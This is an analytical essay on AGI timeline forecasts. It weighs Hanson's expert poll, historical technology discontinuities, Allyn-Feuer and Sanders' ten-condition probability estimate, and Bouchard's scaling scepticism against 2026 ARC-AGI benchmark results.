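AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, put the answers in a table. According to the introduction to its *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, only one expert saw acceleration, but the table shows four. Three experts saw a steady pace and two saw a slowdown.

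Hanson polled about fifteen people he happened to meet. A larger sample already existed when Baumann wrote, from a 2016 survey in which AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers what fraction of the distance to human level their area had covered since they entered it. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, published after Baumann's post, applies Hanson's method to both samples. It divides each respondent's years in the area by the fraction covered, subtracts the years already worked, and takes the median of the results.

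| Sample | Median years to human level, counted from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's experts (about 15) | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers (107) | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field (8) | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field (38) | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field (69) | 24 |

The method therefore gives answers that differ by a factor of ten, depending on who is asked. Experience explains part of the gap. Perhaps the older researchers were averaging over slow decades that the younger ones had missed, or newcomers overrate what they have seen. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents thought progress was accelerating, and a straight-line extrapolation does not account for acceleration. Still, none of these medians falls within ten years, and Baumann could fairly have cited any of them.

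A deeper problem is that Hanson extrapolated in a straight line, which overestimates the remaining time when growth compounds. Somebody who starts with $1,000 and earns 10% a year will have about $100,000 after 48 years, a tenth of the way to $1 million. Extrapolating in a straight line, they would expect to wait more than 400 more years for the rest, but it would take about 24.

AI research may be like this, because its inputs grow exponentially. The computing power available to researchers had grown about 1,000-fold in the twenty years before Hanson's poll. If 372 more years at "current rates" includes that growth, human-level AI will need about 10^56 times as much computing as researchers had at the time of the poll, which is vastly more than evolution needed to produce us. It is more plausible that the experts misjudged the distance, and that the last 90% would go faster than the first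 10%. Someone who thinks AI lacks ideas rather than computing power can reject this conclusion, because more hardware doesn't help if nobody knows what to run on it.

In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, Hanson gives another reason for his view that AGI probably won't arrive until 2150. In 1983 he read about some dramatic AI demonstrations, left his physics course and moved to Silicon Valley to work on AI. He says that demonstrations like these have appeared every decade since 1950, and that people are bad at judging how far off AGI is. That is a good reason not to get carried away by a demonstration, and not to trust a poll that asks people when AGI will arrive.

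### How often technologies jump

Baumann expected no sudden jump mainly because of a reference class, meaning a set of past cases used to judge a new one. He used gradual attributes of technologies that attract significant investment, such as the top speed of cars, computing power and memory. He thought the point was even stronger if intelligence is a collection of many skills, because a sudden jump would then require progress in many of them at once.

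Baumann also cited AI Impacts' search for exceptions, though the evidence was thin in 2018. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) reports around five verified jumps worth more than ten years of progress, and calls the base rate "extremely low". AI Impacts finished its main study only in 2020, so Baumann could not have used the fuller results, but they do test his premise.

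AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept updating, measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800 now, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and anything larger "large". They called a jump "robust" if they judged that it clearly broke from the earlier trend.

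The researchers started with around ninety suggested jumps and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives (AI Impacts, 2019). In these trends they found 88 jumps of at least ten years, from 63 events. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, these counts are closer to an upper limit than to an ordinary rate.

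On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or 0.2% among trends that had at least one. Over ten years that comes to 1–2%, which matches Baumann's estimate, but only by coincidence. The average includes long stretches of history when little happened, and a century's worth of progress on some AI measure might not produce AGI, or might not be necessary for it.

Grace (2020) came away from the study in *Discontinuous progress in history* thinking that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. She leaves open whether trends jump less when people try harder to improve them, as Baumann assumed. The data give his assumption some support. Features of products that are not their main purpose, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps per trend, while measures close to what a product is for had 0.3, although there were only six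 of those measures. Christiano's explanation, in a conversation with Yudkowsky, is that the more people have searched an area, the more work it takes to do much better, so big industries like machine learning and semiconductors improve very regularly.

Some technologies have jumped ahead of the trend even where people spent heavily. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and the first nuclear weapons were some 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight. But both the funding and the physics were new. By 2018, AI had been well funded for years, and no one had made a discovery in the field comparable to fission.

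The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a more worrying precedent for Baumann. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one had the range to get across. In 1919 the record speed jumped to about four times that of the fastest liner. Baumann's definition of AGI has a similar threshold, because a system must manage every intellectual task to count. A long run of ordinary improvements could therefore end in AGI quite abruptly, once the last missing ability arrived.

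Rates of progress also change. Grace counted a fairly sharp change in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Baumann mentioned jet-powered land speed records as one of the few moderate discontinuities, but thought they were too small to be a useful comparison. The jumps were equal to only 12 to 25 years of progress at the previous rate. But AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* shows that the record had been rising by 1.8 mph a year, and began rising by 164 mph a year around the time of the first jet-propelled vehicle. So the speed of cars, one of Baumann's examples of steady improvement, looks steady only if jet-powered cars are excluded.

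### Smooth progress can be fast

A smooth trend is evidence against a surprise, but how soon it reaches a given point depends on how steep it is and how far it has to go.

Between 1984 and 2018, chess computers went from being weaker than grandmasters to being far better than any human, yet AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the rating of the best program. Grace remarks that the trend was so smooth that a point four years ahead of it stands out. Image recognition is similar. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the (very short) trend in its contest, so anyone waiting for a large discontinuity would have missed it.

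*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth transition to powerful AI might take less calendar time than an abrupt one. Christiano had made a similar point under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". If AI improves gradually, it has large effects earlier, before it is fully general. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objects that this phrasing is disingenuous, because people who expect a gradual transition usually also expect the large effects to come later. He is right about what those people tend to believe, but gradual progress does not imply late arrival, so Baumann needed separate evidence that AI would arrive late.

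The strongest evidence of a steep trend in 2018 was the growth in computing power that Brockman had cited. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) puts the increase since 2012 at 300,000-fold, whereas doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold increase. The growth was a smooth exponential, and Baumann could have found it in May of that year, though it was growth in the inputs to AI rather than in the results.

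Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how far the trend could go before it became unaffordable. On a middling estimate of the computing needed to simulate a brain, 3.5 more years would give a single experiment enough to simulate eighteen years of human thought. With a learning algorithm as efficient as a child's, that might be enough to produce roughly adult intelligence. But nobody had such an algorithm, and estimates of brain computation range over more than eleven orders of magnitude. Simulating the whole evolution of brains was still many decades off.

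Carey also offered a simpler check, which favours Baumann. AlphaGo Zero came six years after AlexNet. If AGI is further from AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was from AlexNet, it should take more than six years, even if the trend continues.

### Money, talent and machines that do research

Baumann claimed that interest in AI and spending on it were already high. This was the easiest of his claims to check in 2018, and the weakest. Interest was high, but spending on any single system was still small. OpenAI believed the largest training runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars. Carey put the cost of the AlphaGo Zero experiment at about $10 million, while Amazon and Google each spent around $20 billion a year on research and development. A company could in principle spend 2,000 times as much on one experiment, and the US government could spend 20,000 times as much on a project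 the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Still, more spending might only sustain the existing rate of progress for a few more years. If performance improves by a similar amount each time computing grows tenfold, a 2,000-fold increase in spending buys a little over three such improvements. The computing used to train AI had already grown tenfold more than five times between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Even progress at the existing rate was not guaranteed. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* estimates that the computing used in the largest runs less than doubled from 2018 to 2021.

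OpenAI later extended its data back to 1959 and found that past AI winters had little effect on the amount of computing researchers used to train models. Another AI winter would therefore not necessarily have stopped the growth.

Baumann wrote only that money will not help much *if* talented researchers are the main bottleneck. That is hard to dispute over one or two years. Over ten, high salaries can draw students into the field and there is time to train them, though this may not produce many more of the very best researchers. It matters more whether AI was short of ideas or of computing power. Matthew argued that it was short of computing power, because most of the key insights were decades old and had been held back by slow hardware. If so, a shortage of brilliant researchers matters much less.

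Baumann found it implausible that AI would vastly speed up progress before it was highly intelligent. But an AI does not have to be generally intelligent to help with AI research. AI Impacts noted that people usually imagine the feedback from AI to AI research starting when AI reaches human level at some tasks, such as AI development, which may happen well before it reaches human level overall. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a later post on Astral Codex Ten, describes a gradual version in which AI does 1% of the work of building the next AI, then 2%, 5% and 50%.

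If AI does a share *s* of the work in negligible time, and people do the rest as fast as before, research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Doing 5% of the work barely helps, doing half doubles the speed, and a tenfold speed-up requires 90%. Baumann was right about "vastly", at least on these assumptions. Whether reaching AGI within ten years requires a vast speed-up depends on how far away it is at the current rate. If it is a century away, as Hanson believed, research must go at least ten times as fast, but if it is twenty years away, doubling the speed is enough.

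### What later years could settle

Matthew wanted something to bet on. He predicted that within a decade AI would pass many impressive benchmarks, including doing high-school mathematics and writing news stories that readers could not reliably tell from a journalist's. He also predicted that progress would stall if hardware stopped getting cheaper, parallel computing stopped improving and spending stayed flat. Brian did not necessarily disagree, because he thought the hard part was combining many skills. He named the whole job of a corporate executive as his task. He said he would be extremely impressed if an AI learned Atari games in about as many tries as a person needs, and would count that as evidence for shorter timelines.

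These are better tests than "ground-breaking", which depends on who is judging. Baumann's transfer example is also fairly concrete, but it assumes that a system trains on one game. A model that has read about thousands of games and then plays an unfamiliar one well has done something at least as useful, and it is not obvious whether it passes. People can track spending, the growth of computing and the share of AI research that machines do. But Baumann's argument depends most on how many breakthroughs a world with short timelines should have produced by 2018, which people cannot measure.

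The argument persuaded at least Matthew, who wrote seven months after his first comment that the ground-breaking discoveries would be obvious if AGI were close, and that AI was probably at least thirty years away. He still saw one argument for short timelines. He roughly calculated that a project with several billion dollars could train a model with hundreds of trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), about as many as the human brain has synapses.

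If AGI has not arrived by late 2028, that will be only weak evidence for Baumann's estimate. Someone who put the chance of AGI at 2% gave this outcome a 98% probability, and someone who put it at 10% gave it 90%, so the outcome would favour Baumann's estimate by only about 1.1 to 1. If AGI does arrive by then, that will favour the 10% estimate by five to one.

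## The argument that too many conditions must all be met

Baumann gave no breakdown of his 1–2% estimate. Five years later, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) published a detailed one for a similar claim in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They listed ten conditions that would all have to be met, gave each a probability, and multiplied these to get 0.4% over twenty years rather than ten.

The two men knew the field and were not hostile to it. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics, for which he studied possible replacements for today's transistors. They expected "stunning advancements in AI" by 2043 and gave AGI, as they defined it, a 41% chance of arriving by 2100. For the probability to rise from 0.4% by 2043 to 41% by 2100, the average yearly chance must be about 45 times higher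 after 2043 than before it. These estimates are coherent, but they mean the argument is mostly that twenty years is too short.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the paper for a contest that Open Philanthropy held to find considerations that might change its mind about AI. The contest received 135 entries, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were not among the six winners.

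### Ten conditions and their product

The contest question was about something like AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" and test for it by whether AI does most human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. An AI that outperformed every human but cost more than that to run would fail the test, as would a cheap one that couldn't do most human work.

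Each probability in the table assumes that all the conditions above it have come true. The last column multiplies as it goes.

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Somebody invents a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
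| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The probability of meeting all five technical and industrial conditions is about 1%. The probability of avoiding all five kinds of derailment is 38%, which cuts the 1% to 0.4%. No single number looks absurd. The authors invite readers to substitute their own numbers and predict that they will struggle to get above 10%. To reach 10%, the ten numbers have to average about 79%.

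### What an hour of AI work costs

The 16% for running costs lowers the total more than any other number, and it rests on a comparison with the brain. Paul Christiano, who argued with the authors at length after they posted the paper, understood them to estimate the brain's useful work at 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, because they counted each firing of a synapse as worth millions of operations.

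A rough calculation shows why that makes $25 an hour hard to reach. A leading AI chip of 2023 did about 10^15 operations a second and rented for perhaps $2.50 an hour. Matching the brain would therefore take between 100,000 and a million chips, at $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. To reach $25, that cost has to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. If computing per dollar doubles every two to three years, it will grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in twenty years. The rest has to come from software that needs much less computation than the brain does. Christiano read the paper as giving a 20% chance to software a thousand times more efficient than biology. On those assumptions, 16% is a reasonable estimate.

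The problem lies in the assumptions about computing. Estimates of the brain's computation vary enormously, and this one is near the top of the range. Christiano pointed out that it does badly where it can be checked. If artificial neurons need millions of operations to match each firing of a synapse, then matching the human visual cortex should take millions of times more computing than anybody had ever used. Yet by 2023 machines equalled people on many measurable tests of perception. The reply to Christiano was that an AI probably doesn't have to simulate neurons precisely, and that AI was already vastly better than brains at some things. Both statements are reasonable, but they make it harder to see why estimates of the brain's computation should determine what an AI lawyer would cost.

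It is now possible to look at prices directly. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, takes tasks that METR had timed with human software engineers and divides what an AI spends on a task by the number of hours a person would need. For models released in 2025, he finds:

- Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour on the lengths of task where it was most economical, and $13 near the limit of its ability
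- GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks of 45 minutes, and $120 on tasks of two hours
- o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could manage, which is more than a human engineer

Ord worries that progress at the frontier may come from spending more and more. An agent at the limit of its ability also fails half the time. If the buyer can try again, each success costs twice as much, and somebody still has to check the work. A reply to Ord found that the cost of AI relative to human labour had not risen from one frontier model to the next, and was no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of what a person would cost, the length of task that AI could complete was doubling about every three months.

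Whoever is right about the trend, the highest of these prices is 14 times the $25 target and the lowest is a sixtieth of it. All are far below $250,000. But they are all for software tasks that the models could at least sometimes do, and nobody knows what it would cost to run an AI that could do the rest. The paper predicted that early AGI would be "expensive and uneven", and o3 at its limit was both. But the paper's 16% estimate already assumes that suitable algorithms exist, and on that assumption it looks much too low. A probability above a half is easier to defend.

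Correcting this number alone does not justify expecting transformative AGI soon, because raising it from 16% to 80% brings the overall probability to only 2%.

### Learning speed, robots and factories

The 40% estimate for learning faster than humans concerns how long it takes to train an AI in the real world. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself overnight because a computer can simulate a Go board perfectly and can tell who won. Simulated streets, however, differ from real ones, and finding out that an action causes a crash is expensive. Self-driving car companies therefore had to send out fleets with human supervisors, and in 2023 their systems were still learning more slowly than teenagers. Sanders also struggled to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming teacher by practising on millions of children. If suitable algorithms arrived only in 2038, there would be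 about four years left to train them for nearly every job.

Christiano answered that people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, and that a company can run 10,000 copies of an AI at once and pool what they learn. He thought this would very probably cut the calendar time at least tenfold. He also thought AI would learn to do research before it learned physical skills such as swimming. A person needs about twenty years to become a researcher, so an AI that learned no more efficiently but ran ten times as fast would need two, and could then help solve the remaining problems. Sanders said he was "pretty open to updating higher" on this condition. Sanders was right that real-world feedback is slow, but that is a much better reason to doubt that AI will learn plumbing quickly than to doubt that it will learn mathematics quickly.

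The case for needing better robots is stronger. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders observe that many people around the world would gladly steer a robot by remote control for $1 an hour. These operators have general intelligence already, yet hardly any employer hires them for this. That suggests the bodies are not good enough, and no improvement in the AI's mind fixes that directly. (Christiano's view was that a sufficiently capable AI could get by with existing bodies, and an ordinary human-level one could not.)

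The 46% estimate for chips and power already assumes that a world on its way to AGI builds factories and power plants far faster than in 2023. It leaves out any speed-up from AGI itself, because the first AGI can't help build the chips that its own training requires. The authors' example, in the discussion of the paper, was a training run of 3 × 10^30 to 3 × 10^35 operations. If the 100,000 or so processors behind GPT-6 Astra were each five times as fast as the 2023 chip and ran at full speed for a year, they would perform about 1.6 × 10^28 operations, roughly 1/200 of the low end of that range.

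Ord's prices allow a rough estimate of how many chips it would take to do most of the world's work. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $0.40 pays for about a sixth of an hour on one chip, and $13 pays for about five hours. Replacing a billion full-time workers at those rates would take between 40 million and 1.2 billion chips running day and night, at least 400 times as many as OpenAI used for Astra. Chip production therefore remains a serious obstacle to transformative AGI as the paper defines it, though a single AGI in a data centre, once trained, would need only a tiny fraction of that capacity.

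### The same numbers under Baumann's definition

Baumann set no price limit and asked only about intellectual tasks, so the calculation should leave out the $25 limit and the robots. Whether it should include mass production of chips is debatable. An AGI that exists in only one building would meet his criteria, but if training it takes as much computing as the paper suggests it might, the chips would have to be mass-produced first. Whether to include learning speed is also debatable, because most of the paper's examples are physical tasks.

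The table below removes these conditions one after another from the authors' list. The authors did not publish or endorse the results, which are new calculations from their numbers. The ten-year column assumes a constant hazard rate.

| Conditions left out | By 2043 | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Price and robots | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Price, robots, and chips and power | 9% | 4.6% |
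| Price, robots, chips and power, and learning speed | 23% | 12% |

Leaving out only the price and robot conditions gives almost exactly 2%, Baumann's upper figure. Leaving out all four conditions gives slightly more than the 10% he was arguing against. So a reader who accepts every probability in the paper can still take either side of the 2018 dispute, depending on what counts as AGI.

The arithmetic is crude. The authors chose their odds of derailment for a world in which transformative AGI arrives only just before the deadline, and an easier target would leave more room for delays. Even if the target set no limit on the AI's price, the AI would still have to be cheap enough for somebody to pay for it. But an easier target would certainly raise the probability, since the authors said they would have forecast higher probabilities for AGI merely "as smart as humans", or for AI that more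 than doubled the world's output.

### Whether it is fair to multiply ten numbers

Multiplying probabilities is valid when each one is conditional on the earlier events having happened. For three events, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), and the same rule holds for ten. But Yudkowsky thinks people who argue this way usually get an answer that is much too low, and he calls the pattern the "multiple-stage fallacy".

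His example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, for a combined probability of about 1.6%. By the following March, Trump had survived four. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of winning, while the probability on prediction markets was 74%. A candidate who has survived four such stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the estimates for the later stages should have been higher.

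The effect can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI research is equally likely to go well, giving each of five steps a 90% chance, or badly, giving each a 20% chance. Someone who considers each step on its own will give it 55%, and multiplying five of those gives 5%. The true probability of all five is nearly 30%. A careful forecaster would give the first step 55%, the second 77%, because success at the first suggests that research is going well, and the third 87%, with later steps higher still. The paper's first three numbers instead fall from 60% to 40% to 16%. That can be right only if each step is so much harder than the previous one that the added difficulty outweighs the evidence from earlier successes.

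Yudkowsky also objects that people forget alternative routes and avoid probabilities close to 100%. If ten steps each have a 95% chance, all of them will happen 60% of the time. A forecaster who thinks 95% sounds too confident and writes 80% for each step will get 11%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference article on the argument, warns that readers who have studied overconfidence are especially easy to fool this way, because 90% sounds reckless to them.

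Not everyone accepts that this is a fallacy. Yudkowsky had cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) will work as an egregious case. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he had considered other routes and found them much less likely, and that he would like to see whether the method fails in practice before anyone calls it a fallacy. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Listing many routes to an outcome can also bias an estimate upward. Someone who lists ten independent routes to AGI and gives each a 10% chance will arrive at 65%.

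Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They concede that a framework with ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds", and ask whether theirs is fair. They say they kept the steps generic to allow for alternative routes, so no particular algorithm has to succeed. They admit to one strong assumption, that AGI before 2043 will run on ordinary transistors from expensive factories, which seems safe. They say their conditional probabilities assume a world on course for AGI, with much cheaper chips and faster construction, but also more risk of war, regulation and engineered pandemics. They add that their modest probabilities reflect uncertainty, and that a critic who wants a high overall probability has to be very confident about every step.

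This is a good answer to Yudkowsky but a weaker one to Christiano, who doubted that the items are necessary steps. Correct conditional probabilities don't help if AGI doesn't require all five. If an algorithm is unusually efficient, AGI needs fewer chips. If chips are plentiful, the algorithm can be less efficient. A very capable AI can work with poor robots. Christiano compared this to adding up five random quantities, each equally likely to be above or below its average. All five will be above average only once in 32 times, but their total will be above average half the time.

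Some of the conditions also overlap. Christiano asked what the 60% for algorithms meant, and was told that it was the chance of algorithms that can learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute". Slow learning and heavy use of computing therefore already lower that number, and they are counted again under learning speed and running costs.

Wars, pandemics and regulation raise a similar difficulty. The paper's 70% is the chance that no war delays AGI past 2043, and it does not assume that a war would make AGI impossible. A three-year delay would push AGI past that date if it would otherwise have arrived in 2042, but not if it would have arrived in 2032. So anyone who thinks the paper is too pessimistic about the technical steps has to raise the other probabilities too. The present window closes in 2036, which leaves less room for delay, and a serious war over Taiwan,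 where most advanced chips are made, could well determine whether AGI arrives in time.

By the end of the exchange, both sides agreed that they disagreed most about how much AI will speed up its own development. If the speed-up is large, success at one step makes the others much more likely, and the paper's later probabilities are too low. If it is not, the need for robots and tens of millions of chips is a good reason to expect that machines will not be doing most human work by 2043, though an estimate of 0.4% would still be too low.

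The condition about algorithms matters most for Baumann's question. The paper gives it a 60% probability, noting that much easier problems were taking longer than expected and that AI scientists have a long record of overconfidence. It also calls higher forecasts "completely reasonable". To put the probability of AGI within ten years at 1–2% on these grounds, a sceptic needs a specific reason to think that the algorithms will not be developed in time.

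## The argument that current methods cannot become general

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that today's AI lacks an ability that general intelligence requires, that more data and computing power will not supply it, and that nobody knows how to build it in. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI within seven years well below 0.1%, and considered it less likely than Jill Stein running for the Green Party in 2028 and winning the US presidency.

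Bouchard (2025) gave the fullest version of the argument a few weeks later in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post first called "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence". Bouchard's best guess for the probability of AGI by the end of 2032 fell to perhaps less than 0.01% in that post, and a later footnote gave less than 0.02% by the end of 2034. Baumann's 1–2% is at least fifty times higher than either figure.

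Part of the difference comes from the definition. Bouchard requires AGI to match people in reliability, adaptability, creativity and data efficiency, so if a person can learn something from one example, the AI must too. An AI that did every existing job well, but had needed a billion examples of each, would not meet this definition. It might pass Baumann's test of "any intellectual task a human can" do, although learning an unfamiliar job is also an intellectual task that people can do.

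### Why more data might not help

Bouchard starts with how slowly machines learn. DeepMind's agent AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated many human games, because the game was too complex to learn from scratch, and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard generously supposes that a professional reaches that level at 35, after playing sixteen hours a day since birth. That is about 23 years of continuous play, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

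Learning speed matters because opponents adapt. Some top players suspect that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because each region has only 200 Grandmasters, who played it repeatedly and worked out how to beat it. AlphaStar had stopped learning, so it could not adjust. Bouchard thinks most jobs also require adapting to change, and that an ability barely counts as a skill if it works only while nothing changes.

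If AI needs 2,500 times as much experience as a person, its developers could try to supply it. Bouchard gives five reasons why they will fail:

- By Toby Ord's calculation, scaling up the reinforcement learning of language models by as much again as developers already have would take a million new data centres and five times the world's annual electricity.
- AI cannot learn from video as language models learn from text, and an AGI has to be able to see.
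- For many skills there is hardly any data. Almost nobody records psychotherapy sessions or closed-door negotiations.
- Most work keeps changing, and a system that needs thousands of examples will always be behind.
- Language models fail to generalise even where data is plentiful and nothing changes.

Bouchard's boldest claim was about generalisation, and it was wrong. In November 2025, Bouchard asked why the trillions of tokens that language models had produced did not contain one correct and novel idea in any academic field, and doubted that a million times more data and computing would yield the first. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and AI has since helped to settle much more famous ones. Bouchard had called weak generalisation a "fundamental" feature of deep learning, and after being so wrong about it should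 no longer be 99.98% sure of the conclusion.

The electricity argument correctly rules out reaching AGI by running the same kind of training a million times longer. Bouchard adds that each repetition multiplies the effort by a million, so the next one would take a trillion data centres, which nobody could build. But the argument does not apply to methods that learn more from each attempt.

The video argument is weaker. People blind from birth have general intelligence, so it is not obvious that AGI must see. Meta had also released V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from over a million hours of video, in June 2025. It then needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings to plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, though this is still far from human vision.

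The points about scarce data and changing work remain. Both depend on the claim that AI needs thousands of examples to learn anything new, which researchers have tested directly.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, an AI researcher formerly at Google, devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is close to Bouchard's definition, so the tests are a fair way to check the argument.

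In early 2025 sceptics often cited ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which language models scored close to zero. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unexplained games released in March 2026, is a better test of learning speed. At each step the AI sees only a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions the AI takes on each level with the number people take when they first play the game. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. A system that needed 2,500 times as much practice as a person would score almost nothing.

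| When (2026) | System | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

People can solve all of the environments. But GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it learned these games faster than most of the people who tried them.

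People disagree about which column to believe. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher figure to the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers. The harness does explain the difference, since the model is the same, but it does not contain the rules of the games. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, while in the other it also keeps its earlier reasoning. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the other set-up seems fairer for comparing models with people. The standard one is better for comparing different companies' models.

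Memory alone can make a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and summarise long sessions.

By September, ARC Prize had observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. This weakens the possible objection that people supply the intelligence when they design the harness. The objection had some merit in July, because Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened, and use it to plan, a procedure that human players don't need to be given.

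These results refute the claim that AI cannot learn anything new from a little experience, but they don't show that it can learn everything that way. The games are small and turn-based, and nothing in them resembles a Grandmaster studying the AI's habits. Astra was efficient only in the number of actions it took, and the evaluation cost $19,000 even in the cheaper set-up.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and intends its tasks to require new ideas. Models may well do badly at first, but how long they keep doing badly matters more for a ten-year forecast. On ARC-AGI-3, they did badly for less than six months.

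### Learning that lasts

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed once its developer releases it. Anything it learns during a session is lost unless something stores it, whereas people get better at their jobs for years. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning without losing what was learned before. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) lists it as one of six missing ingredients, along with hierarchical planning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Bouchard says language models have made no progress on any of them.

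The simplest substitute for further training is to let the AI keep notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tries a few actions at a time and records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files. The agent can still use these files after earlier text has dropped out of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Its weights had not been trained on the test games, but it scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard, running offline for nine hours on a single graphics card.

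Notes work well when what the AI has learned can go into words or code. An experienced editor or negotiator probably couldn't write down most of what they know, and an AI that had to reread five years of notes before each task would soon run out of room in its context window. Better search and summaries might get around this, but nobody has shown that they work for a whole career of experience.

The more ambitious approach is to let the model change its own weights. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), trained a model to write study material from a new passage and then update itself on that material. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% when it had trained on the passage alone. But later updates tended to damage what earlier ones had taught it, an old problem called "catastrophic forgetting"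 that the paper did not solve.

Developers also replace their models often. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra by December, and it can train each new model on more recent material. An AI that learns of a change in its work three months late is at a disadvantage, but it isn't permanently frozen, as AlphaStar was. Scott Alexander's complaint that developers have only clumsy substitutes for continual learning still seems about right. It is much less clear whether those substitutes will be enough, and a probability of 0.02% requires near-certainty that they won't be.

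### What other doubters of scaling expect

Bouchard also points out that around three-quarters of AI experts doubt that scaling up language models will lead to AGI. The figure comes from a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

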